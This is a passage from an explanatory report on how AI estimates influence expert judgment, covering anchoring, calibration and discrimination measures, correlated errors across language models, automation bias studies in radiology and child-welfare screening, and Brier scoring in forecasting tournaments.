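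The trial also found that the AI's second opinions were often not independent. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but in a sample of cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time. When the AI was not given a doctor's answers, its list included all three of the diagnoses that a doctor had given for the same case only 3% of the time.

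*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports the same kind of influence in simulations with eight newer and older models, where a doctor's reasoning sometimes improved the AI's later answers and sometimes made them worse. An analyst who tells a language model that she puts the chance of a ceasefire at 30% may therefore get back an estimate close to 30%. She will probably feel reassured, even though the two estimates agree partly because hers influenced the model's.

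If an AI is much more accurate than the expert and rarely makes serious errors, seeing its estimate before making her own will usually improve hers, because she will stay closer to it. If she often has information that the AI lacks, or if somebody needs her judgment as a check on the AI, she should make her estimate first and leave it out of the prompt.

### Several numbers at once

Professionals seldom see an AI's estimate alone. A credit analyst rating a company may also have last year's rating, which can be a second anchor. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, studied such situations with a credit-rating AI that was more accurate than its users. They ran six studies, each with three sessions.

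Over the sessions, people's first estimates became more similar to the AI's advice, even though they made them before seeing the advice for that company. *The Confidence Equation*, the authors' summary for Journal of Management Studies, reports that their accuracy also improved. This looks more like learning than anchoring. It also means the weight on advice can understate an AI's influence on experienced users. Someone who has absorbed the AI's way of rating companies may hardly change her estimates when she sees its advice, because they are already close to it.

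People were more likely to revise their estimate when the AI's advice was further from it, but they moved a smaller share of the distance toward the advice. This resembles the pattern with human advisors. The effect depended on how much experience people had with the task.

Lee and colleagues found that a second number can weaken or strengthen the influence of an AI's estimate, depending on how close the two numbers are. The additional information made people's first estimates less similar to the AI's advice, but when it was close to the advice, people moved toward the advice more readily.

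A second number can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. Suppose last year's rating was 70 out of 100, the AI used it to arrive at 72, and the analyst's own estimate is 55. She may feel that two independent sources disagree with her, although the AI's estimate mostly repeats the old rating, and her 55 may reflect the one thing that has changed since last year.

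## Taking on the AI's confidence

An AI's estimate often comes with a sign of how reliable it is supposed to be, such as a percentage, the words "I am sure" or a long explanation. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a ceasefire at 30% and an AI puts it at 60%. She may move further toward 60% because the AI worded its answer confidently. If the AI had estimated 31%, she might have kept her own number and felt surer of it. After months with an AI that attaches "95% confident" to most of its answers, she may start saying 95% where she used to say 80%, even on questions she answers alone.

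People call all of this "borrowed confidence", but the weight on advice measures only how far an expert's estimate moves toward the AI's 60%. Feeling surer doesn't change her estimate, but it can determine whether she looks for more evidence, asks a colleague or warns a minister.

### Measuring confidence

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judgments prove right. Suppose the analyst answers 100 yes-or-no questions and says how sure she is of each answer.

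| Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 20 points |

She is well calibrated when she says 60% and overconfident when she says 80% or 95%. Researchers often report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of questions at each confidence level. Hers is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 20, or 8 percentage points. The measure ignores whether confidence is too high or too low, so an underconfident person could get the same score.

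If she had said 67% every time, she would have been perfectly calibrated, because she was right on 67 of the 100 questions, but nobody could have told from her confidence which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, how often a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

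### Confident human advisors

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisors who had judged the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor, partly because they thought he knew more. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic.

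The heuristic is sensible if confident advisors are usually right. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when they aren't. Participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, then saw an advisor's answer with a stated confidence that averaged either 95% or 30%. Some advisors were right on five photographs in a row and others were wrong on all five.

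In the first experiment, with 184 people, participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. The confident advisors who kept getting it wrong received the lowest credibility ratings, 2.23 on a five-point scale, against 2.84 for equally wrong advisors who had sounded unsure. The second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the advisor was. Their average weights on advice were:

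| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available for a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free feedback, the difference could be due to chance, and people followed accurate advisors more than inaccurate ones. Without feedback, confidence mattered and accuracy didn't. (The weights are high throughout, probably because participants knew that the advisors had seen full-body photographs.)

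When people had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback, they did so for an average of 1.58 of the five photographs if the advisor sounded unsure, but only 0.63 if the advisor sounded confident. So they checked less often on the confident advisors, whose advice they were more inclined to follow. An intelligence analyst who seldom learns how events turned out is in much the same position as the participants without feedback.

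Palmeira and Heath (2025), however, found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was very certain.

### What language models know and what users think they know

A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with users' estimates of the chance that the answer was right. The 301 American participants each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o.

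The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination score of about 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The explanations left out much of the information the models had about which answers to doubt.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the models' explanations and whether they were worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Participants' confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants' discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

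Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the AI's wording happened to match its internal probability. In these cases participants were better calibrated and better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted. Experts often could replace it, so wording that matches the AI's internal probability may help them more than it helped these participants.

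Hedging helps only if it falls on the answers that are likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier research in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making people more accurate. How finely an AI marks its uncertainty also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty word by word, or nearly so, made people agree with the AI more, apparently without helping them find its errors. A single rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

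A percentage that a model simply writes down when asked may be less informative than a phrase, even though it looks more precise. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have expressed uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to choose a number.

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked five models yes-or-no questions that required reasoning and had them state their confidence. GPT o1, the most accurate, averaged 95% confidence but was right 73% of the time. According to the researchers' regression, GPT o1 was right about 86% of the time when it stated 100% confidence, and its accuracy fell by about 28 points for each ten-point drop in confidence. That implies about 44% accuracy at a stated 85%,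 which is worse than chance, though a user would probably have taken 85% as fairly safe. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a user can't tell from the percentage whether they are.

Confident AI advice doesn't always persuade people. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an AI classified statements as truthful or deceptive. When its accuracy was low, participants' judgments were about 6 points from its indecisive accusations and 40 points from its very confident ones. Some of that increase is expected, because anyone who stays near the middle of the scale will be far from an extreme verdict. But participants were only 23 points from very confident verdicts of "truthful", so they seem to have resisted accusations in particular.

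### Becoming surer of one's own answer

Sun and colleagues also measured how a model's answer affects people's confidence in their own. Online participants answered a question, saw the answer from one of the three most accurate models, and could then revise both their answer and their confidence. Other participants also saw the model's stated confidence, and a control group revised without help.

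Seeing a model's answer made people 5.6 to 7 points more accurate, but their confidence rose by more. Their overconfidence, initially about 4 points, grew by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer and by 7.6 if they also saw the model's confidence. Showing the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy. The changes came from people who had been unsure at first, while those with above-median confidence hardly changed in accuracy or overconfidence.

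Other evidence is weaker. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) randomly gave some of 300 Americans an AI's suggestions for planning events. Average self-confidence after the task was no higher with the AI than without it, although they conclude that the suggestions increased people's confidence in themselves. With the AI, people's confidence afterwards depended less on their confidence beforehand, which could mean that unsure people became more confident and sure people less so. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was highly certain, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

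Several studies find that agreement with an AI raises people's confidence more than disagreement lowers it. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), participants who diagnosed symptoms with an AI's help became more confident when it confirmed their diagnosis but hardly less confident when it contradicted them. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports that novices who disagreed with an AI lost less confidence if they switched to its answer than if they kept their own.

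Some of this asymmetry is justified, though it looks like a bias. Suppose the analyst is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the AI on 80%. The table shows the results over 100 questions both when their errors are unrelated and when they make many of the same errors because they rely on the same reports.

| | Unrelated errors | Many shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 68 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 18 |
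| Only the AI right | 24 | 12 |
| Only the analyst right | 14 | 2 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 90% | 79% |
| Chance that the AI is right when they disagree | 63% | 86% |

If her errors and the AI's are unrelated, her confidence should rise 20 points, from 70% to 90%, when the AI agrees with her. When it disagrees, she should switch to its answer and be 63% sure of it, a drop of only 7 points. An experimenter who compares the two changes has to separate people who switched answers from people who didn't.

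When many errors are shared, agreement should raise her confidence only to 79%, and most of that rise comes from the AI's better record. If the AI were also right only 70% of the time, and both were wrong on 25 questions, an agreed answer would be right 72% of the time, so she would learn almost nothing from the agreement. It is easy to make the mistake of counting shared evidence twice, because agreement looks the same however many errors the two share.

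### When several AIs agree

An expert who doubts one AI can ask another, but will often get the same answer. In *More Isn't Always Better*, 260 Japanese crowdworkers received predictions from one, three or five AIs about strangers' incomes, reoffending or dating choices. Each AI was right 70% of the time. In two of the three tasks, people were more accurate with three AIs than with one. Five AIs were no better than three. People usually became more confident after the advice, however many AIs gave it.

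Unanimity had a large effect on whether people with three AIs changed their answers:

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the right answer, AIs unanimous | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Switched to the right answer, AIs split | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Kept the right answer against a wrong majority, AIs unanimous | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept the right answer against a wrong majority, AIs split | 60% | 75% | 65% |

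A single dissenting AI therefore helped people keep many correct answers, but it also kept them from correcting many wrong ones. When people had disagreed with the AIs at first, their final answers were only slightly more accurate if the AIs were unanimous than if one dissented, and the difference was statistically significant only for income. Participants reported feeling little pressure, so most probably treated unanimity as evidence. Unanimity was weaker evidence than it seemed, because all the AIs for a task were simple models trained on the same 500 cases.

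Language models from different companies share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

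Asking one model repeatedly is weaker still. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 is an old model and these questions were hard for it, so the error rate won't carry over to current models, but a model can still repeat the same wrong answer.

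### Matching the AI's general level of confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether working with an AI changes how confident people are in general in *As Confidence Aligns*. They asked 270 American crowdworkers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and stated an average confidence of 80.4%. Even when working with the AI, participants gave their own answer and confidence before seeing its prediction for that person, so the experiment measured a general shift in confidence rather than a reaction to particular advice.

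Participants' average confidence was 0.42 standard deviations closer to the AI's in the middle round than in the first, and still 0.30 closer in the last round, when the AI was gone. Li and colleagues call this confidence alignment. Participants' unaided accuracy stayed at about 64%. Most were already overconfident, though less confident than the AI, and for them, being closer to the AI's confidence went with worse calibration. Alignment was weaker among participants who learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and by the last round their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than in the first.

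An important limitation of the experiment is that nobody completed the three rounds without an AI. Most participants started below 80%, so if practice alone made them more confident, they would have seemed to align with the AI. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above the AI's level came down. But people whose confidence is unusually high in one round tend to be a little less confident in the next anyway. A stronger test would randomly assign people to an AI that states 65% or one that states 95%, and compare the two groups' own confidence afterward.

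Colombatto and colleagues found no such lasting effect. People who had received AI advice on two events were no more confident before planning a later one alone. However, the AI gave no confidence figure for participants to match, and they used it only twice. Alignment is plausible, especially since earlier studies found it between people, but it is less well established than the extra confidence that Sun and colleagues measured.

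### What an expert would need to know

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and online workers. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells are an exception, but it is unclear whether their confidence caused their reliance on the AI or resulted from it. Experts may be less affected by a long explanation because they can check it. They may also resemble the confident participants in Sun and colleagues' experiment, who hardly changed. But many experts get little feedback, and confident advisors were most persuasive, and people's confidence aligned most strongly with the AI's, when feedback was scarce.

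Agreement between an expert and an AI is sometimes strong evidence, so just telling her to be less confident would be too crude. She would need to know how often the AI has been right at each level of confidence it states, so that she can read "85%" as 44% if that is its record. She would also need to know how often she and the AI have been wrong together. In the example with many shared errors, her employer could tell her that the answers they agree on are right 79% of the time. If she consults several AIs, she needs to know how often they are right when they all agree.

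A radiology department could collect enough cases for these figures in a few months, but an analyst who forecasts ceasefires might need years. By then, a newer model with a different record would probably have replaced the AI.

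## Failing to notice wrong AI estimates

Sometimes an AI's estimate rests on a plain mistake, such as another patient's scan, a news report that doesn't exist or a database query that came back empty. An expert should give such an estimate no weight, however accurate the AI usually is, but she can do that only if she notices the mistake. Automation bias means accepting an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself, and so missing its errors. It differs from anchoring, in which a doctor may know that a number is worthless and still end up too close to it.

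Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when a doctor orders a biopsy because an AI put a healthy patient's cancer risk at 60%. An omission error is missing a problem that the system did not flag, as when a doctor sends a sick patient home because the AI put the risk at 2%. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives the example of pilots in highly automated cockpits, who may rely on automatic warnings instead of looking for trouble themselves. In a 2017 review cited by Rosbach and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera estimated that wrong output from a medical decision aid makes a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely.

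### Hits and false alarms

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which a person gathers clues that an output may be wrong until she has enough to step in. Her hit rate is the share of wrong outputs she overrides, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she overrides. Both rates are needed to judge how well she monitors, because someone who overrode everything would have a perfect hit rate.

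Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, and an expert overrides half of the wrong outputs and a tenth of the right ones. She makes 10 good overrides and 98 needless ones. Although she is five times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, she increases the number of errors from 20 to 108 if each needless override replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The table shows the effect of changing the AI's error rate while her two override rates stay the same.

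| AI errors per 1,000 cases | Good overrides | Needless overrides | Share of overrides that are good | Errors after her overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 80 | 56% | 180 |
| 100 | 50 | 90 | 36% | 140 |
| 20 | 10 | 98 | 9% | 108 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 1% | 101 |

She reduces the number of errors only if

hit rate × AI's error rate > false-alarm rate × (1 − AI's error rate)

At her rates, overriding helps only if the AI is wrong in more than one case in six. She could override less often, but she would then catch fewer errors too. The standard model of detection assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for right outputs and another, with a higher average, for wrong ones. Under this model, cutting her false alarms from 10% to 1% would lower her hit rate from 50% to about 15%. She would make 3 good overrides and 10 needless ones, which is still worse than never overriding. For her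 overrides to help, she would have to get better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

This assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. If accepting an AI error is more than about ten times as bad as overriding the AI needlessly, her 10 good overrides outweigh the 98 needless ones. A missed cancer may well be that much worse than an unnecessary scan. Needless overrides also do less harm if her disagreement only prompts a second opinion. A hospital would then need 108 second opinions to find 10 errors.

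The rates in the example are close to those Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured in *EduPanel*. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of quality. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The raters disagreed with 44% of the changed scores that the researchers counted as valid tests, and with 10% of the scores that were about right. Since about a quarter of these scores were wrong, nearly 60% of the raters' objections were justified. If only 2% of the scores had been wrong and the raters had disagreed at the same rates, about 8% of their objections would have been justified.

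People can also reject wrong AI advice without noticing that it is wrong, if they mostly keep their own answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. Berger and colleagues conclude that people both used the advice too little and were poor at telling good advice from bad.

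People may also become less suspicious as errors become rarer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern that radiologists' threshold for flagging an abnormality may shift with the share of cancers in their reading list. Someone who sees one AI error a month would probably override the AI less often than someone who sees one every hour, and up to a point that is reasonable. Experimental results are therefore hard to apply to real systems, because researchers typically plant errors in a quarter to a half of the cases.

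### Doctors who received wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

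| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the gap between the columns also includes the help from the right ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have been correct 60% of the time alone, the right suggestions added 20 points and the wrong ones took away 40. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. However, the study shows that experience can make people selective about which suggestions they follow. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though still less than half the time. When it was right, they did no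 worse than the inexperienced ones.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does compare the same readers with and without AI. Its nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both ways. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI's marks but only 23% with them. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the false marks may have influenced the very experienced readers too.

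With language models, the wrong advice comes as fluent text. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use the usual reference sources and recommendations from GPT-4o. Half got the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half got versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

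Doctors offered unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages cover all six cases, but the researchers planted errors in only three. If the errors did harm only in those three, the loss there was about 28 points. The doctors were free to ignore the AI, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. GPT-4o is an old model, but that matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and were testing the doctors.

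The closest test of how experts respond to a wrong AI estimate is *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), which gave 20 trainee radiologists written reports on 15 invented breast cases. Each report came with a line such as "AI estimated malignancy risk: 20%" and a short interpretation. For each case, half the trainees saw a figure that fitted the findings, and the others saw one that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points.

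Among doctors in their first three years of training, the AI's wrong figures cut the share of correct management decisions from 77% to 45%. For malignant cases, the share fell from 92% to 48%. Among doctors in their fourth or fifth year, it hardly changed, going from 91% to 89%. The senior group's median confidence in the AI's figure, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 5 when the figure was right and 1 when it was wrong. The junior group's medians were 4 and 3. The junior doctors seem to have had some doubts about the wrong figures, but many followed them anyway.

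Surprisingly, doctors with four or five years of training resisted wrong advice better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study, probably because the tasks differed. The trainees read a report that already described the findings, and a senior trainee can assign a risk category from such a description almost by rule. An estimate 40 points away from that category is hard to miss. The radiologists had to interpret the image themselves, and a suggestion one or two categories away may have looked like a reasonable second opinion.

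### Do people check a better AI less?

An expert who expects to find one error in 50 outputs has less reason to check than one who expects to find one in five. In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions. Suppose a recruiter can always find the right answer by studying an application closely, but the effort bothers her as much as a 10% chance of a mistake would. She checks only when the AI's chance of being wrong is above 10%. If that chance is 15% for each application, she checks them all and makes no mistakes. If it is 8%, she checks none and makes mistakes in 8% of cases. She prefers the more accurate AI because an 8% chance of a mistake bothers her less than the effort of checking, but her employer may not share that preference.

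To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters. Each decided which of 44 applicants were good enough at maths to interview, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so the right answers were known. Each recruiter had either no AI, an AI that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, or one that was always right. The instructions included the AI's approximate accuracy. Recruiters got feedback on 12 practice applications, then judged the other 32 without feedback. The table gives the results, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

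| AI | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 72% |
| Right 75% of the time | 30 seconds | 75% |
| Right 85% of the time | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Always right | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters spent less time on each application with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. So the weaker AI seems to have made people work harder, rather than the stronger AI making them work less. The number of application sections they opened did not differ significantly.

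There is little evidence that the difference in effort affected accuracy. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point scale that also accounted for their confidence, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this result would replicate. He also points out that the instructions gave the two AIs different praise as well as different percentages, so it is unclear which difference the recruiters reacted to.

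Collins mainly objects that the recruiters with the better AI overrode it too often. They were right 74% of the time but would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, so their needless overrides outnumbered their good ones by about 11 per 100 applications. Recruiters with the perfect AI overrode it about 15% of the time, although the instructions listed its accuracy as above 99%.

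Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a person who makes the effort gets the right answer. But the recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, so extra attention was unlikely to improve on an AI that was right 85% of the time. Inattention is dangerous when checking would have revealed the error, as it might for a doctor who can look up a test result the AI never received.

### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

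De-Arteaga and colleagues studied people in that position: call screeners at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether to send someone to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turned hundreds of items from public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would end up in care, it labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

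The county later discovered that a technical fault had made the software calculate some inputs wrongly, often returning zero where the records contained something. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The fault created an experiment that would be unethical to run on purpose. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the tool should have shown and compared the scores with the screeners' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

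The screeners were not ignoring the tool. They investigated 58% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label before they had the tool, and 71% afterwards. But they did not follow it blindly either:

- Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and only about 30% of the rest.
- Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the fault had lowered it by more than 12 points.
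- They investigated 66% of all cases that showed the mandatory label, but 57% of those that showed it by mistake.

Later outcomes also supported the screeners' decisions. When the fault had lowered a score to between 11 and 15 and a screener ordered an investigation anyway, social workers opened a case for the family more than half the time. They did so in 15% of other investigations with scores in that range.

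The screeners caught scores that were too low much better than scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, only slightly more than the 34% of mandatory labels they overrode overall. An alarming detail in a call can show that a score of 12 is too low, but the lack of one doesn't show that a score of 19 is too high. The screeners may also have thought it worse to miss a child in danger than to investigate unnecessarily. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found the opposite pattern among judges in Maryland. When clerical errors changed the recommended sentence, the judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but follow ones that were too lenient for violent crimes.

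The screeners had several advantages over the participants in most experiments. They heard the call, which the tool did not use. They could also open the public records that the tool drew on and see the information it was missing. And they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. Screeners hired later might not know how to reach a decision without it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether they would do as well.

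The screeners probably did not realise that the scores were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they had not. A screener who judges each case mainly on the call and the records, and uses the score to decide when she is unsure, will override many wrong scores without suspecting any of them. Overriding the scores protected the children in those cases but did not get the software repaired.

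"Wrong" here also means only that the score differed from what the tool should have calculated. The correctly calculated score could itself have been a poor prediction. The screeners corrected for a software fault, so the study cannot show how well they would correct for errors in the model.

### When a wrong number is noticeable

An expert who makes her own estimate can notice a faulty AI estimate when it is unusually far from hers. How far it has to be depends on how accurate both normally are. Suppose an auditor's estimates of a bank's unpaid loans are typically off by $10 million and an AI's by $5 million. If their errors are unrelated, their estimates will typically differ by √(10² + 5²), or about $11 million, even when nothing is wrong. If she investigates any gap more than twice that size and the errors follow a bell curve, she will raise a false alarm in about 5% of ordinary cases.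 The table compares how often she and a more accurate auditor using the same rule would notice a fault that shifts the AI's estimate.

| Size of the fault | Auditor with a typical error of $10 million | Auditor with a typical error of $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 14% | 28% |
| $20 million | 42% | 80% |
| $40 million | 94% | over 99% |

So an expert who is less accurate than the AI can still catch its largest errors, and greater skill helps most with medium-sized ones. Dong and colleagues also found that raters objected more often to larger errors. The raters objected to 29% of the scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off.

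This only works if the expert's estimate doesn't contain the same mistake. If the auditor and the AI both use a list of loans from which the bank has left out its worst borrower, both estimates will be too low and the gap between them will look normal. She could discover the omission by talking to someone at the bank, but not by studying the list more carefully. An expert also has to know enough to recognise an error. One of the videos in Dong and colleagues' study placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI's report flagged this, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. They would presumably have missed the same mistake in an AI's output.

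In Dong and colleagues' study, an AI error that raters failed to notice usually did not affect their scores, because they had already recorded their own and mostly kept them. They revised only 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error, and 17% after seeing a correct AI score.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people how a model works helps them spot its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula, with the amount that each feature added to the price. Most of the apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

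People who saw the formula corrected these predictions less than people who didn't. They didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, which suggests that the formula hadn't simply made them trust it more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail drew attention away from the odd combination of rooms. Two of their later experiments support this. When people estimated the price before seeing the model's prediction, those with the formula corrected the errors better than similar groups had in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared.

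The participants were not experts, and an estate agent would probably notice an extra bathroom. But a doctor who has ten minutes to see a patient and read four paragraphs of a language model's reasoning also has to divide her attention. If the child-welfare tool had displayed its inputs, a screener might have noticed one wrongly set to zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the screener might equally have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

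The rarer an AI's errors are, the longer an expert must spend checking to find each one. If a check takes three minutes and catches half of the errors, an expert whose AI is wrong in 2% of cases will spend about five hours for each error she catches. If the AI is wrong in 0.2% of cases, she will spend about 50 hours. It isn't clear that time pressure makes experts accept more errors. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more when hurried and another in which they relied on it less. How hard the output is to verify may matter more than time pressure.

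Doctors also get little practice at spotting wrong outputs. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, a doctor who handles 500 cases a year will see about 10 wrong outputs, and she can learn from them only if someone tells her which ones they were. Feedback on forecasts is even slower. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where a right answer already exists and could in principle be found, from prediction, where even the best model will often be wrong. An analyst therefore learns little about a single ceasefire estimate from the outcome. She has a better chance of catching a mistake in the AI's reasons, because she can check today whether the talks it mentions took place.

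## Forecasters advised by language models

An analyst learns little about an AI's advice from one event, such as a ceasefire, but forecasting tournaments score people on hundreds of events. Many people give probabilities for the same questions before anyone knows the answers, and the organisers later rank them by accuracy. Researchers can check whether forecasters who see an AI's estimates do better than those who don't, and better than the AI alone.

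### The Brier score

Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a probability and the outcome, averaged over a forecaster's questions. Suppose the analyst gives an 80% chance to a ceasefire, 30% to a snap election and 60% to an interest-rate cut, and only the ceasefire happens. Her squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, so her Brier score is 0.16. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25.

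Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by reporting what they believe. If the analyst correctly thinks an event has a 70% chance, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she reports 50% and 0.30 if she reports 100%. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, and others multiply scores by 100.

### Machine forecasts before language models

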